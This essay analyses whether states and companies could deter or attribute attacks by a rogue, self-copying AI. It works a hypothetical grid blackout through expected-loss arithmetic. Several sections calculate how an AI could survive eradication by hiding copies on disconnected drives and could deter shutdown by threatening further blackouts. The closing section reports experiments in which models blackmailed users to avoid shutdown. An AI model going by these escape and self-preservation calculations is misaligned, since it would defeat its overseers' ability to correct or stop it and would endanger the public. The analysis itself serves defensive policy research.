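# Deterring and attributing attacks by a rogue AI with no territory

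## What deterrence needs from its target

Deterrence discourages an attack by making the attacker expect to end up worse off for it. Strategists worked out most of the theory between the late 1940s and the mid-1960s, with the United States and the Soviet Union in mind. A newer question is whether it would work against a rogue AI, an AI system that acts against the wishes of its developers and users and outside their control. Such a system would have no land or population, and it might exist in many copies at once. The job of deterring it would fall to the incumbents, meaning the states and companies that already hold power when it appears and the obedient AI systems that work for them.

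In a hypothetical case, the power fails across a large region on a winter evening. Engineers find that someone has altered the control software at several substations. Within days, investigators begin to suspect an AI that has run for months on servers rented through false accounts and on hacked office computers in a dozen countries. The operation cost a few thousand dollars in computing, and the blackout causes billions of dollars in losses and kills people. The head of government wants to deter anyone from trying this again and asks whom to threaten.

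*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organisation, ran over two months from spring 2025. Current and former officials and policy analysts played senior members of the US National Security Council. The scenario began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and had no known culprit. The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they leaned towards a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. A government could not do all three at once. In the second half, the organisers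 told the players that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, which is more certainty than a real government could count on after a week. The exercises are evidence of how officials reason, but not of how an AI would react to a threat, because no AI took part.

The blackout took few resources to cause, which matters as much as the missing culprit. When an attack takes far fewer resources to mount than it destroys, or than defending against it requires, defenders can be much stronger than the attacker and still lose ground, since they have to guard every substation while the attacker needs to find only one weak one. Partly for this reason, Byrnes argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) that even powerful and well-behaved AGIs (artificial general intelligences, AI systems with broadly human abilities) would in many scenarios fail to protect the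 world from out-of-control ones. If defenders cannot count on stopping every attack, they have good reason to look for a way to deter the attacker.

### Punishment and denial

Deterrence by punishment threatens the attacker with a loss after the attack. Deterrence by denial persuades the attacker that the attack will probably fail or won't be worth the trouble. The distinction comes from the political scientist Glenn Snyder, and lecture notes from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) credit it to his *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Snyder also separated deterrence from defence. In a passage that Yamashita quotes in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, he wrote that deterrence works on an enemy's intentions, while defence reduces the enemy's capability to do damage. A good lock does both, because it keeps burglars out and the sight of it discourages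 them from trying. Snyder conceded that nobody can draw a perfectly sharp line between denial and punishment. For example, a grid operator who traps an intruder and wipes out its tools both stops the attack and inflicts a loss on the attacker.

Deterrence by punishment depends on the target in a way that defence does not. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, which distinguishes brute force from the power to hurt. Brute force seizes, blocks or destroys regardless of what the enemy wants, so it works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. The power to hurt works only by influencing the victim's choices. The victim must therefore be able to feel pain or have something to lose, know which conduct will bring the harm, and believe that holding back will avert it.

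Schelling used prison to distinguish deterrence from physical restraint. If its purpose is to keep criminals off the streets, its success is measured by how many are behind bars, whereas if its purpose is to frighten people out of crime, success is measured by how few have to be. He used traffic to show where deterrence stops working. A driver who noses into an intersection is threatening damage, usually to both cars, in the hope that the other driver values his own, and that threat "will not work against an unmanned vehicle."

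Schelling's unmanned vehicle was a car with nobody inside to care about a crash. A rogue AI that can plan a blackout is also unmanned, but it chooses actions for their expected results. It would not have to feel anything to meet Schelling's test, since having something to lose is enough. For an AI, "gain" and "loss" can mean the outcomes that its choices tend towards and away from.

### The condition

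Whether a threat works comes down to a comparison between six quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| B | what the attacker gains if the attack succeeds | 100 |
| s | the chance that the attack succeeds | 0.3 |
| k | what the attack costs to mount | 1 |
| a | the chance that the victim traces the attack to the attacker in time to act | 0.5 |
| r | the chance that the victim, having traced it, retaliates | 0.5 |
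| D | the loss that retaliation inflicts on the attacker | 1,000 for a state, 40 for an AI |

The threat deters the attack when

a × r × D ≥ s × B − k

The right side is what the attack is worth if nobody responds, here 0.3 × 100 − 1 = 29. The left side is the loss the attacker should expect from a response. A state with cities, an army and an economy has 1,000 to lose, so it expects to lose 0.5 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 250 and does not attack. An AI with only 40 to lose expects to lose 10, so it attacks. The units are arbitrary, and only the proportions matter.

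The state in this example would hold off even if it thought the victim had just a 6 per cent chance of tracing the attack, because it would still expect to lose 30. To deter the AI by punishment alone, incumbents would have to raise the combined chance of tracing and retaliating from 0.25 to 0.725, which takes a little over 85 per cent on each. If the AI had less than 29 to lose, even certain tracing and retaliation would not deter it.

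Denial acts on the right-hand side, by lowering s or raising k, so it does not require knowing who attacked. The same AI would give up if better defences cut its chance of success from 0.3 to 0.11. Without any threat of punishment, they would have to cut it to 0.01, because the AI loses only 1 by making an attempt. That small loss makes the AI hard to deter. If it were 20, the AI would hold off with its chance of success still at 0.3 and the threat of punishment unchanged. When RAND's players looked for steps worth taking whoever was to blame, they also proposed denial measures, which were hardening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and the military, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and drones.

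Yamashita reproduces a similar inequality that the political scientist Alexander George elaborated, p(C + R) > (1 − p)B, where p is the probability of retaliation, C the aggressor's cost, R the damage the aggressor expects and B the benefit. With the numbers above (p = 0.25), it again implies that the state is deterred (250.25 against 75) and the AI is not (10.25 against 75). But it uses a single probability where three are needed. It assumes that the aggressor collects the full benefit whenever there is no retaliation, and it doesn't distinguish a defender who could not find the culprit from one who did but failed to retaliate. That distinction matters when the attacker may be untraceable, because forensic work raises a, while resolve and prepared plans raise r.

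All six quantities are the attacker's own estimates, so a weapon it doesn't know about can't deter it, and an attacker that overrates its own stealth may attack even if the victim is sure to find it. The condition also describes a single decision. An attacker that can fail unnoticed and try again has better overall odds than s. For example, three attempts with a 0.3 chance each will succeed at least once about two times in three, for a total cost of 3.

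### Why the threat works between nuclear states

Between nuclear-armed states, every term on the left is high. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) note in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, that satellites detect launches and forensic scientists can study the debris of a nuclear explosion. An attacker therefore could not expect to get away with it, which puts a close to 1. For D, Schelling estimated in 1966 that the United States was threatening a hundred million deaths in response to a Soviet surprise attack.

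Strategists have argued most about r, the credibility of the threat. According to Defense Priorities (2025), a US think tank, a target has to perceive both the capability and the will to carry out a threat. Will is harder to show than capability when the target can hit back. Yamashita, drawing on Snyder, rates the probability of carrying out a nuclear punishment as generally low, and describes how Europeans came to doubt, once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, that Washington would risk those cities to protect theirs. There was much less doubt that the United States would retaliate for an attack on itself. Because D is so large, r can also be small. If a is close to 1 and D is 1,000, a 3 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to outweigh the gain of 29 in the example. Schelling made a related point in *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of his book, where he argued that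 how badly the threatener would suffer from carrying out the threat need not matter much, so long as the other side believes the threat.

Albert Wohlstetter argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) that nuclear weapons do not produce a stalemate automatically, and that deterrence in the 1960s would take sustained effort and hard choices, above all for forces based close to the enemy. So even in the nuclear case, which is the favourable one, governments had to build up the conditions that deterrence needs.

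### An attacker with no known address

Take away territory, population and a known location, and a, r and D can all fall together.

Attribution was a problem for deterrence before AI. In his 2010 article *Defending a New Domain*, William Lynn, then the US deputy secretary of defense, observed that a missile comes with a return address and a computer virus generally does not. He concluded that Cold War models of assured retaliation do not apply to cyberspace. A National Academies study of cyberattack explained that a credible threat of punishment requires knowing whom to punish. Generous and colleagues expect AI to make attribution harder, through weapons whose origins are hard to trace and disinformation that hides the perpetrator.

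A government might also hesitate more over r. In the blackout case, the AI's computers belong to cloud companies and to offices whose staff do not know what is running on their machines. Many of these computers are in friendly countries. Bombing or disconnecting them on suspicion would harm innocent people, and a government might not be able to do it thoroughly. RAND's players doubted that the United States could shut down the systems at risk on a wide scale, and many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once rogue agents had spread as far as they had in the scenario.

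D, what the target stands to lose from retaliation, may be small for an AI. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein points out that AI systems may have no civilians, cities or physical territory. He is concerned with limits on war: two sides that both have cities can agree to spare them, but humans and AIs may have no matching targets to spare. The same absence removes the things that a retaliating state would normally threaten. Among other remedies, Goldstein suggests that humans might grant AI systems territory, which would also raise D by giving them something to lose. Copying lowers D further, since an AI that runs in many places may lose little when one of them is shut down.

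Because the three terms multiply, halving each of them cuts the expected loss to an eighth. They are also likely to fall together, because an AI that spreads itself thinly over many owners' machines in many countries becomes harder to trace, harder to strike and loses less from any one strike.

Generous and colleagues go further and write that such an AI "cannot be coerced by the promise of retaliation." This seems too strong. They argue for it without an experiment or a historical case to support it, and they describe the AI as "self-preserving", so by Schelling's test it has something to lose. Their pessimism depends on the AI also being able to replicate, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy. At that point, they say, sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect. An AI might reach that point, but the one in the blackout case has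 not.

A rogue AI with no territory still runs on other people's machines. Every copy occupies chips in a building that draws power from a grid and sits in some state, where police, courts or soldiers can reach it. The AI's hosts, the owners of those computers, can switch them off whether or not they knew what was running there. Hosts also help with attribution. Players in RAND's exercise recognised that the government would depend on the owners and operators of affected networks for information about what the AI was doing. Incumbents who find the machines can turn them off by brute force, whatever the AI would prefer. Deterring the AI by threatening to do so is harder, because the AI has to expect that it would lose something it could not restore from a copy elsewhere.

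## What retaliation could take from an AI that can copy itself

In the blackout case, retaliation could target the AI's running copies, the stored files from which it could start new ones, its computing power, its money, any human helpers, and whatever progress it has made towards its goals. The AI's expected loss, D in the deterrence condition, depends on how much incumbents destroy and how much the AI could replace.

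| What the AI could lose | Who could take it | Cost to bystanders | How the AI might recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running copies | Hosts, or police acting through them | Small on a rented server, large if the copy runs something people need | Restart from stored weights |
| Stored weights | Whoever can find and wipe every file | Searches of many private devices | No way back once every file is gone |
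| Computing power | Cloud companies, chip owners, states | Lost service for other customers | Rent or steal more |
| Money | Banks, payment firms, courts | Frozen accounts for people whose names it used | Earn or steal more |
| Human helpers | Police, employers, online work platforms | Small, apart from mistaken accusations | Recruit others |
| Progress on its goals | Depends on the goal | Depends on the goal | Depends on what else it has left |

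Retaliation could most easily take the AI's running copies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the off switch as a practical safeguard when a model runs on known infrastructure. Someone still has to recognise the danger in time, trace it to machines within reach and interrupt it without creating a worse hazard. A cloud company that finds the blackout AI on its servers could shut down those copies in minutes with little disruption to its other customers.

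The AI could then restart from its weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with the file and enough hardware can load. Stored weights send no traffic and use no power, so they are much harder to find than a running copy. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes containment, which cuts an AI off from the infrastructure it needs, from neutralisation, which removes it. He argues that if authorities lift containment before neutralising the AI, dormant copies can restart and undo their progress. Replacing the network and computing equipment would make neutralisation nearly certain, but he doubts that anyone would do it unless the damage had come close to threatening human existence.

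An AI can copy its files but not the chips it runs on, so if it loses its machines it has to rent, buy or steal others, which takes money or successful break-ins. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, propose strong identity checks on cloud computing, online finance and online work platforms to keep rogue AIs from spreading and gathering resources. The same checks would make the losses from retaliation last longer, since an AI whose bank accounts had been closed could not simply open new ones. Retaliation would also harm some innocent people. The blackout AI rented its servers through false accounts, and if it used real people's names, those people would find their own accounts frozen.

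Barnett and colleagues also suggest publicity campaigns urging people not to cooperate with rogue AIs, which could deprive an AI of some helpers without any need to punish them. In a wider sense nearly everyone helps, because people make the chips and keep the power stations running. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that a partnership in which people keep bargaining power because AI needs what they supply becomes unstable once AI is far more capable. AI does depend on people for now, but this is hard to use as a threat, because people can't stop running the grid for the AI without cutting off everyone else.

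An AI that cares about results would mind losing progress on its goals most, but this loss is the hardest for outsiders to assess. Freezing accounts hurts an AI that wants money much more than one that wants to discredit a politician and has already released the forged documents. Threatening to block further progress works only on an AI that expects to make some, even where incumbents can carry out the threat. Gruetzemacher notes that systems that know they will soon be replaced may take significant risks.

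### Finding every copy

When METR, a US organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024, leading models could not yet carry out every step of spreading on their own. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from the research group Palisade, reported that a model could break into other computers and set up working copies of itself there without human help.

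If a rogue AI has 500 copies and incumbents find each one with 99 per cent probability, independently of the others, the chance that they find all 500 is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent. On average, five copies survive.

How much that loss matters to the AI depends on what it values. An AI that values its total computing power loses 99 per cent of it, while one that needs only a single surviving copy loses almost nothing, because at least one copy survives more than 99 times in 100. If each AI counts losing everything as 1,000 and stands to gain 29 by attacking, like the state in the earlier example, D is 990 for the first AI and about 7 for the second. With a one in four chance that the victim both traces the attack and retaliates, the first AI expects to lose about 248 and does not attack. The second expects to lose less than 2, and it would attack even if tracing and retaliation were certain,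 because a loss of about 7 is still smaller than the gain of 29.

Searching harder helps little. Incumbents would need a 99.86 per cent chance of finding each copy to have even odds of finding all 500, and a 99.998 per cent chance to be 99 per cent sure of finding them all.

Most goals probably fall between these two extremes. An AI with a long project doesn't need all 500 copies, but it would rather not start over with five. Five copies have to double between six and seven times to become 500 again. If the AI can double its numbers every week, it loses less than seven weeks. If each doubling takes six months, because the AI has to earn money for hardware or break into well-defended machines, it loses more than three years. Retaliation against copies therefore sets the AI back much more when incumbents also make computing power hard to get.

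Investigators who found one copy would learn a good deal about the rest, contrary to the assumption in the calculation so far. Copies of the same model run the same software and probably communicate in similar ways, so a signature that exposes one may expose many, and all of them may share the same weakness. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that investigators discover a flaw that gives away every copy. Otherwise they search machine by machine and find each copy with 90 per cent probability. They still find any particular copy 99 per cent of the time, but the chance of finding all 500 rises from 0.7 per cent to 90 per cent. The average number of survivors is still five, but in most cases there are none, and when investigators fail to discover a flaw there are about 50. The AI that needs one survivor now has a D of 900, so it does not attack.

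An AI that foresees this can keep a copy that behaves differently from the rest. Suppose it stores one on a disconnected drive that investigators have only a 20 per cent chance of finding. The chance of finding every copy then drops to 18 per cent. With the other numbers unchanged, the AI still doesn't attack, because it would expect to lose 45. With two such drives the chance is under 4 per cent, and the AI attacks. But someone has to connect a drive to suitable hardware before the copy on it can run, so the AI's survival may come to depend on a person, whom the police can find and who can change their mind.

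A flaw shared by the AI's copies is awkward to use as a threat. It deters the AI only if incumbents describe it, and the AI can then remove it from its copies. A weakness the AI can't remove would make a better threat, because incumbents could discuss it openly. The most promising candidate is the AI's need for hardware.

### How much hardware a capable AI needs

Barnett and colleagues think it would be relatively straightforward, technically, to shut down an AI that runs only in data centres. They think it would be much harder, and perhaps impossible, once the AI has spread to personal computers. Where an AI could run depends on its size.

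Public evidence on this comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released one of the strongest, Kimi K3, in 2026. Its model card reports 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and scores close to those of the best closed models of that July. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, it scored 88.3, against 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot stores the parameters at about four bits each, so the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes and fit on a portable drive.

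Running the model takes far more than a drive. Its page lists as compatible a Dell server that holds eight accelerators (processors built for AI work). According to Northflank, a cloud hosting company, Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more accelerators for production use and has not published a minimum. An AI of this size could therefore run outside the giant data centres, for example in a university's machine room, but not on a home computer. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone would take more than 40 of them. Gruetzemacher expects that an AI that spread itself in pieces over many consumer devices would run very slowly.

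Smaller models can run on consumer hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that one gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best AI of 6 to 12 months before. Epoch thought the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers of small models tend to tune them to the tests. A rogue AI forced off servers could hand its work to such a model, but this successor would be less capable and might have different goals. An AI that cares about its own goals might consider this a serious loss.

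Retaliation that drove a large AI out of data centres would take away much of its ability and speed, and perhaps leave it as files on a drive. That is a useful threat against an AI with ambitious plans. Incumbents could start with chip makers and distributors, who know where they shipped the accelerators. Barnett and colleagues rate the tracking of these shipments as technically ready. They give monitoring or restricting consumer hardware their lowest rating, which means that not even a working prototype exists.

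The threat gets weaker every year, though, because the hardware needed for a given level of ability keeps shrinking. The best open models are also not far behind the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated the gap at about four months on its general index of ability. In October the gap in cyber abilities was six to seven months, according to *Open-weight models*, a page that collects Epoch AI's findings. A copy that has lost its place at the frontier can therefore still mount cheap attacks. The same page reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each.

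### Responses that would reach every copy

If incumbents can't find the copies one by one, they might try to hit all of them at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper by Vermeer (2025), examines three ways to do that. He assumes an AI that has spread around the world, or is about to, and that poses an imminent and catastrophic danger. The options are ones the United States could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice. The paper leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and methods to deter, coerce or persuade the AI, although he thinks these are likely critical to an overall strategy.

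The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground, producing an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics below. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at more than 75 per cent of peak strength would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, nobody knows how much equipment would fail. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse considerably, and large computing facilities may be among the better shielded buildings. The power grid is more exposed, so the pulse might do more harm to the people who depend on the grid than to an AI with shielded machines or backups. The detonations would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers.

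An internet shutdown would be meant to stop copies from spreading and coordinating, as in the scenario METR described. The internet has no central switch, so a government would need to control many companies abroad at the same moment, or have physical access to a large share of the more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 undersea cables. A capable AI might still find routes that ordinary users would not. Vermeer concludes that a shutdown would at best contain the AI. People would then have to track down its copies without using the internet.

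He also considers using other software against the rogue AI. One version, "digital vermin", would multiply on the same machines as the rogue AI and use up the computing power it needs. The other, a hunter AI, would find the copies and delete them. Incumbents could give the hunter whole data centres, a large advantage over a rogue AI that had to rely on stolen machines. But the limits that keep a hunter under human control might also make it lose to an opponent that has none. Vermeer finds these tools more likely to work than the other two options, but highly speculative.

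He judges all three as ways to defeat an AI and finds none reliable, which is part of why he puts prevention first. As threats, they rank a little differently, and the nuclear option is the least credible. An AI could reasonably doubt that a president would black out much of the United States to punish it for blacking out one region. Sending out a hunter AI would harm bystanders far less, so that threat would be easier to believe once a working hunter exists.

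### What retaliation costs the incumbents

Nuclear states hesitate to carry out threats against each other because the other side can hit back, but a state threatening a rogue AI may hesitate because it would harm itself. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that shutting down an AI that is part of power grids, communication networks or the financial system might disrupt civilisation.

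Gruetzemacher sorts the possible responses by this kind of damage. The mildest class stays within a single facility. The middle class shuts down groups of data centres, cuts networks or disables robots. The most severe shuts down power and production across wide areas, and he expects it to affect billions of people through lost medicine, food and water. He says authorities should move up a class once the AI is doing about as much damage as the response would. This rule is sensible for emergency management, but it leaves a gap in deterrence, because an AI that knows the rule can keep each attack below the level that would trigger the next class. The blackout did billions of dollars of damage and killed some people, and a national network shutdown would probably do more harm.

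His remedy is to make society better able to survive its own countermeasures, with reserves of food and medicine and spare power capacity. Leaders who know that a shutdown will do manageable harm are more likely to order one, and an AI that knows this has more to fear. The reasoning is sound, though he backs it with no model or test, and the remedy would not help leaders find the copies.

Retaliation against a state inflicts pain to keep a promise, and the victim may see little point in it once the damage is done. Retaliation against a rogue AI also stops the copies it reaches from attacking again, which gives the victim a practical reason to go through with it. That reason is weaker when the victim is less likely to find the copies.

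Suppose the blackout AI would do another $30 billion of harm if left alone, and that only complete eradication would stop it. Disconnecting all the suspect servers and offices would cost their owners and customers $20 billion. If the copies share a flaw and the chance of eradication is 90 per cent, the operation prevents $27 billion of harm on average, which justifies the cost. If the AI has one well-hidden drive and the chance is 18 per cent, it prevents only $5.4 billion, which does not. The hidden drive therefore lowers what the AI expects to lose from retaliation and also gives incumbents a reason not to retaliate. With the fixed odds of retaliation used earlier, one drive wasn't quite enough to make an attack worthwhile, but it is enough once the AI works out that incumbents will probably hold back. If preparation cut the cost of disconnection from $20 billion to $4 billion, retaliation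 would make sense again.

The example harshly assumes that partial success achieves nothing. An AI cut from 500 copies to five would probably do less harm for a while, and that alone might justify the operation. But shutting down copies just to reduce harm could weaken deterrence, because an AI saves no copies by holding back if incumbents would shut down every copy they found whether or not it had attacked.

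### The threat in the other direction

An AI could also make threats of its own. After causing a first blackout, it might threaten another in colder weather if anyone interferes with its servers. Governments are responsible for hundreds of millions of people who need electricity, water and hospitals, and the AI has no population they could threaten in return.

The deterrence condition works the same way with the roles reversed, and several terms favour the AI. It would easily know who had attacked it, since a government that disconnects thousands of servers does so openly. It could inflict large losses. It also has, at very little cost, a force that can survive a surprise attack, which the nuclear powers spent heavily to get. If an AI has 500 copies and incumbents have an independent 99 per cent chance of finding each one, at least one copy survives 99.3 per cent of the time.

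Whether incumbents can deter the AI or the AI can deter them may depend on how well it has hidden one file. In the blackout example, with preparation having cut the cost of disconnection to $4 billion, the AI threatens a further $40 billion of damage if any copy survives. Incumbents think a surviving copy would have an even chance of causing that damage. With the hidden drive, some copy survives 82 per cent of the time, so they expect retaliation to cost them about $16 billion. The operation was worth only $1.4 billion, so they leave the AI alone. Without the hidden drive, a copy survives only one time in ten, the expected cost of retaliation is $2 billion, and the operation is still worth $21 billion.

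The AI's threat also has weak points. A surviving copy can't black out anything until it runs on suitable hardware and gets back into the grid's control systems, and defenders who have just had one blackout will be looking for the way in. To make the threat believable, the AI has to show that it exists and what it can do, which gives investigators evidence they would otherwise lack. A large enough blackout would also shut down the servers the AI runs on, so carrying out its worst threats would endanger the AI itself until it has its own power supply and can do without human maintenance, as the AI in Vermeer's scenario can.

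Even incumbents who believe the threat may prefer to fight. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* draws on a result about conflict from the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell. A side whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger, so the declining side may choose to act before then. For example, an AI may sincerely offer to leave the grid alone in exchange for its servers. But if incumbents expect it to have ten times as many copies within a year, they have a reason to refuse the deal now, even at the risk of a second blackout.

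## Whether a rogue AI would respond to a threat

The calculations so far apply only if the AI knows about the threat, believes it, cares about the loss, and expects incumbents to leave it alone if it does not attack. Governments in a dispute usually meet these conditions because they have embassies, spies and long experience of each other. The AI in the blackout case might fail to meet any one of them, and then threatening a larger loss would not deter it.

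### Understanding and believing the threat

An AI that can plan a blackout can probably understand a warning. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, call the skill it needs strategic reasoning, meaning the ability to predict what others will do and plan around it. They point out that an AI without this skill would not expect people to switch it off, and might be easy to stop. Incumbents therefore mostly don't need to threaten the AIs that couldn't understand a threat.

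A government that doesn't know where the AI runs can still publish its warning, and an AI that uses the internet would probably come across it. A warning published years in advance might enter the training data of later models, and would then reach every copy of those models, including one on a disconnected drive.

It is less clear who would be agreeing to hold back. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* raises this problem for bargains, because a deal with one running instance of a model may not bind the others. If each of 500 copies independently had a one in 1,000 chance of ignoring the warning and attacking, the chance of at least one attack would be about 39 per cent. Copies of the same model probably reason alike, so the real risk may be lower, but incumbents could not conclude from one copy's silence that all of them had agreed.

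A rogue AI would find it harder to believe a threat than to understand it, partly because developers often lie to their models. Developers test models in invented scenarios, so an AI that reads a threat could reasonably suspect another test. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), a research note that its publisher calls rough, proposes that a company choose a special pair of markers and promise never to lie to its models between them, with narrow exceptions. The company would strip the markers from everything that customers type, log each use of them, and have a compliance officer review the log every quarter.

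The scheme suits a model on the company's own servers, where the company controls what the model receives. A rogue AI on rented machines may receive text from anyone, and anyone who learned the markers could copy them. Forethought's draft partly accounts for this by having companies teach models when enforcement is weak. A government could sign its warning cryptographically, which would show who sent it but not whether the sender meant it.

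A rogue AI would have other evidence, though. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI doing research inside an AI company would know a lot about how people deceive models, so it could judge how hard a piece of evidence would be to fake. It also argues that an AI should act as if the world is broadly what it seems, because an AI that is completely deceived can do little about it. Both arguments seem at least as strong for an AI that has escaped and can look things up for itself. But no rogue AI has attacked yet, so it could not look up how incumbents had treated earlier attackers, and the first threat would be the hardest to believe.

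### Caring about the loss

Whether the threat of a loss deters an AI depends on how much it values what it could win. Suppose an AI controls one unit of computing power, and an attack has a one in 1,000 chance of winning it a million units but otherwise loses it the unit it has. If the AI values every extra unit as much as the last, the gamble is worth 1,000 units to it, and the threat of losing one unit would not deter it. If it values a million units only ten times as much as one, the gamble is worth a hundredth of the unit it already has, and it does better not to attack.

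*Making deals with early schemers*, a proposal from the AI safety group Redwood Research, predicts that powerful AIs of the first kind would ignore offers and try to take over. It also lists misaligned AIs that would want much less. One might care about its own well-being, which could take few resources to provide. Another might care about a cause such as animal welfare, or pursue some odd goal without caring much how far it gets. AIs like these have more to fear from losing what they have. Incumbents facing the blackout AI would not know which kind it was, and it would have an incentive to mislead them.

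Whether a threat deters an AI depends on its prospects as well as its goals. With B at 100 and k at 1, an attack is worth at most 99. An AI that values its future at 1,000 and faces a one in four chance of losing it if it attacks expects to lose 250, so it would not attack even if success were certain. If the same AI expects its developer to delete it next month whatever it does, it has no future to lose and expects to gain by attacking whenever the chance of success is above 1 per cent.

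Gruetzemacher remarks that systems facing replacement may take significant risks, which fits this case. Redwood Research examines whether such an AI could instead rely on its successor, which might happen to share its goals, reward it for past help, or come out of training with goals that the older model had secretly influenced. Redwood Research considers each of these a poor bet, and therefore thinks the AI would be open to an offer. These poor prospects also give the AI a motive to take risks if nobody makes an offer.

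An escaped AI no longer has to worry about its developer's release schedule, but it still falls behind newer models. Next year's models will guard the networks it wants to enter, and its chance of success might drop from 30% to 5%. Unless it could improve itself, the AI, rather than the incumbents, would then be the declining side and would have a reason to use its abilities while they still work.

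### The promise to spare an AI that holds back

Schelling held that a threat works only if the target expects to be spared for holding back, a condition strategists call assurance. His example in *The Art of Commitment* is a person who threatens to shoot if someone takes one more step. The one with the gun must also convince the other person that stopping will keep him safe.

Nobody had given the blackout AI any assurance. If police had found it the week before the attack, they would have shut it down for breaking into office computers and renting servers under false names. Let h be the chance that incumbents hunt down and destroy a rogue AI that stays quiet. An attack then costs the AI only the difference between its chance of destruction after attacking and its chance if it had done nothing:

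(a × r − h) × D

If a × r is 0.25 and D is 1,000, the added loss is 250 when incumbents leave quiet AIs alone (h = 0). It falls to 50 when h is 0.2 and to zero when h is 0.25.

This formula treats a × r as the AI's whole chance of destruction once it attacks, as if retaliation were part of the routine search that incumbents were already running. If retaliation were a separate effort added to that search, the added loss would be a × r × (1 − h) × D, which shrinks much more slowly as h rises.

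| Chance that incumbents destroy a quiet AI (h) | Added loss if both use the same search | Added loss if retaliation is a separate search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 250 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 200 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 188 |

The blackout is worth 29 to the AI. If there is only one search, the AI attacks once h exceeds about 0.22, but if retaliation involves a separate search, that threshold rises to about 0.88. The real threshold is probably somewhere in between, because a blackout would give investigators fresh evidence and much more money, but they would rely on many of the same tools and the same cloud companies.

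Economists call the general problem marginal deterrence. George Stigler explained in 1970 that penalties need to rise with the seriousness of the crime, because the law can't deter an offender who already faces the maximum penalty from committing a worse crime. Salib and Goldstein cite him in arguing that penalties would not deter AIs under current law. A developer owns its model and can delete it at will, and has every reason to do so if the model's goals differ from its own, so the threat of punishment adds "no marginal disincentive."

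That conclusion depends on h being close to 1. It is convincing for a misaligned AI still on its developer's servers, where deletion takes minutes. It is too strong for an escaped AI, which may have good odds of surviving as long as it does nothing to draw attention. Such an AI has something to lose by attacking, but it has less to lose as incumbents get better at finding AIs that stay hidden. Incumbents may still want to search for them, since an AI they have destroyed can't attack, but a vigorous search makes the threat of retaliation a weaker deterrent.

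Marginal deterrence also applies to the choice between small and large attacks. Suppose the AI has broken into a hospital's computers and expects the same response to that as to a blackout. Causing the blackout as well would add 29 to its gains and nothing to its expected loss. If the response to the break-in were a loss of 100 instead of 1,000, the AI would expect to lose 25 for the break-in and 250 for the blackout, and would have a reason to stop at the break-in. Incumbents would find it hard to respond this way, because once they had found the AI's copies, they would have to delete only a tenth of them and leave the rest running on other people's machines.

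Incumbents would need something else that they could take away in portions or promise to leave alone. Forethought's draft policy includes one candidate, although for a different purpose. A company would keep the weights of every model it has deployed, so that it could compensate the model later for any harm. With such an archive, incumbents could promise to preserve the weights of a rogue AI that gives itself up, without letting it roam free, and to erase them if it attacks. They could carry out the threat without having to find anything, because they would already hold the file. The threat would matter little to an AI confident in its own hidden copies, but more to one that expected incumbents to find them.

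### Experiments on AI models

Researchers can't yet test threats on a rogue AI, but they have tested how ordinary models behave when people plan to shut them down or overrule them. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes simulated experiments from 2025 in which models from several companies blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. The experiments illustrate what a threat can provoke when the AI has no assurance that behaving well will prevent the shutdown. Such an AI has no reason to behave, and blackmail may look like its only way to avoid shutdown. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing blackmail in those tests, so the old results may not describe current models.

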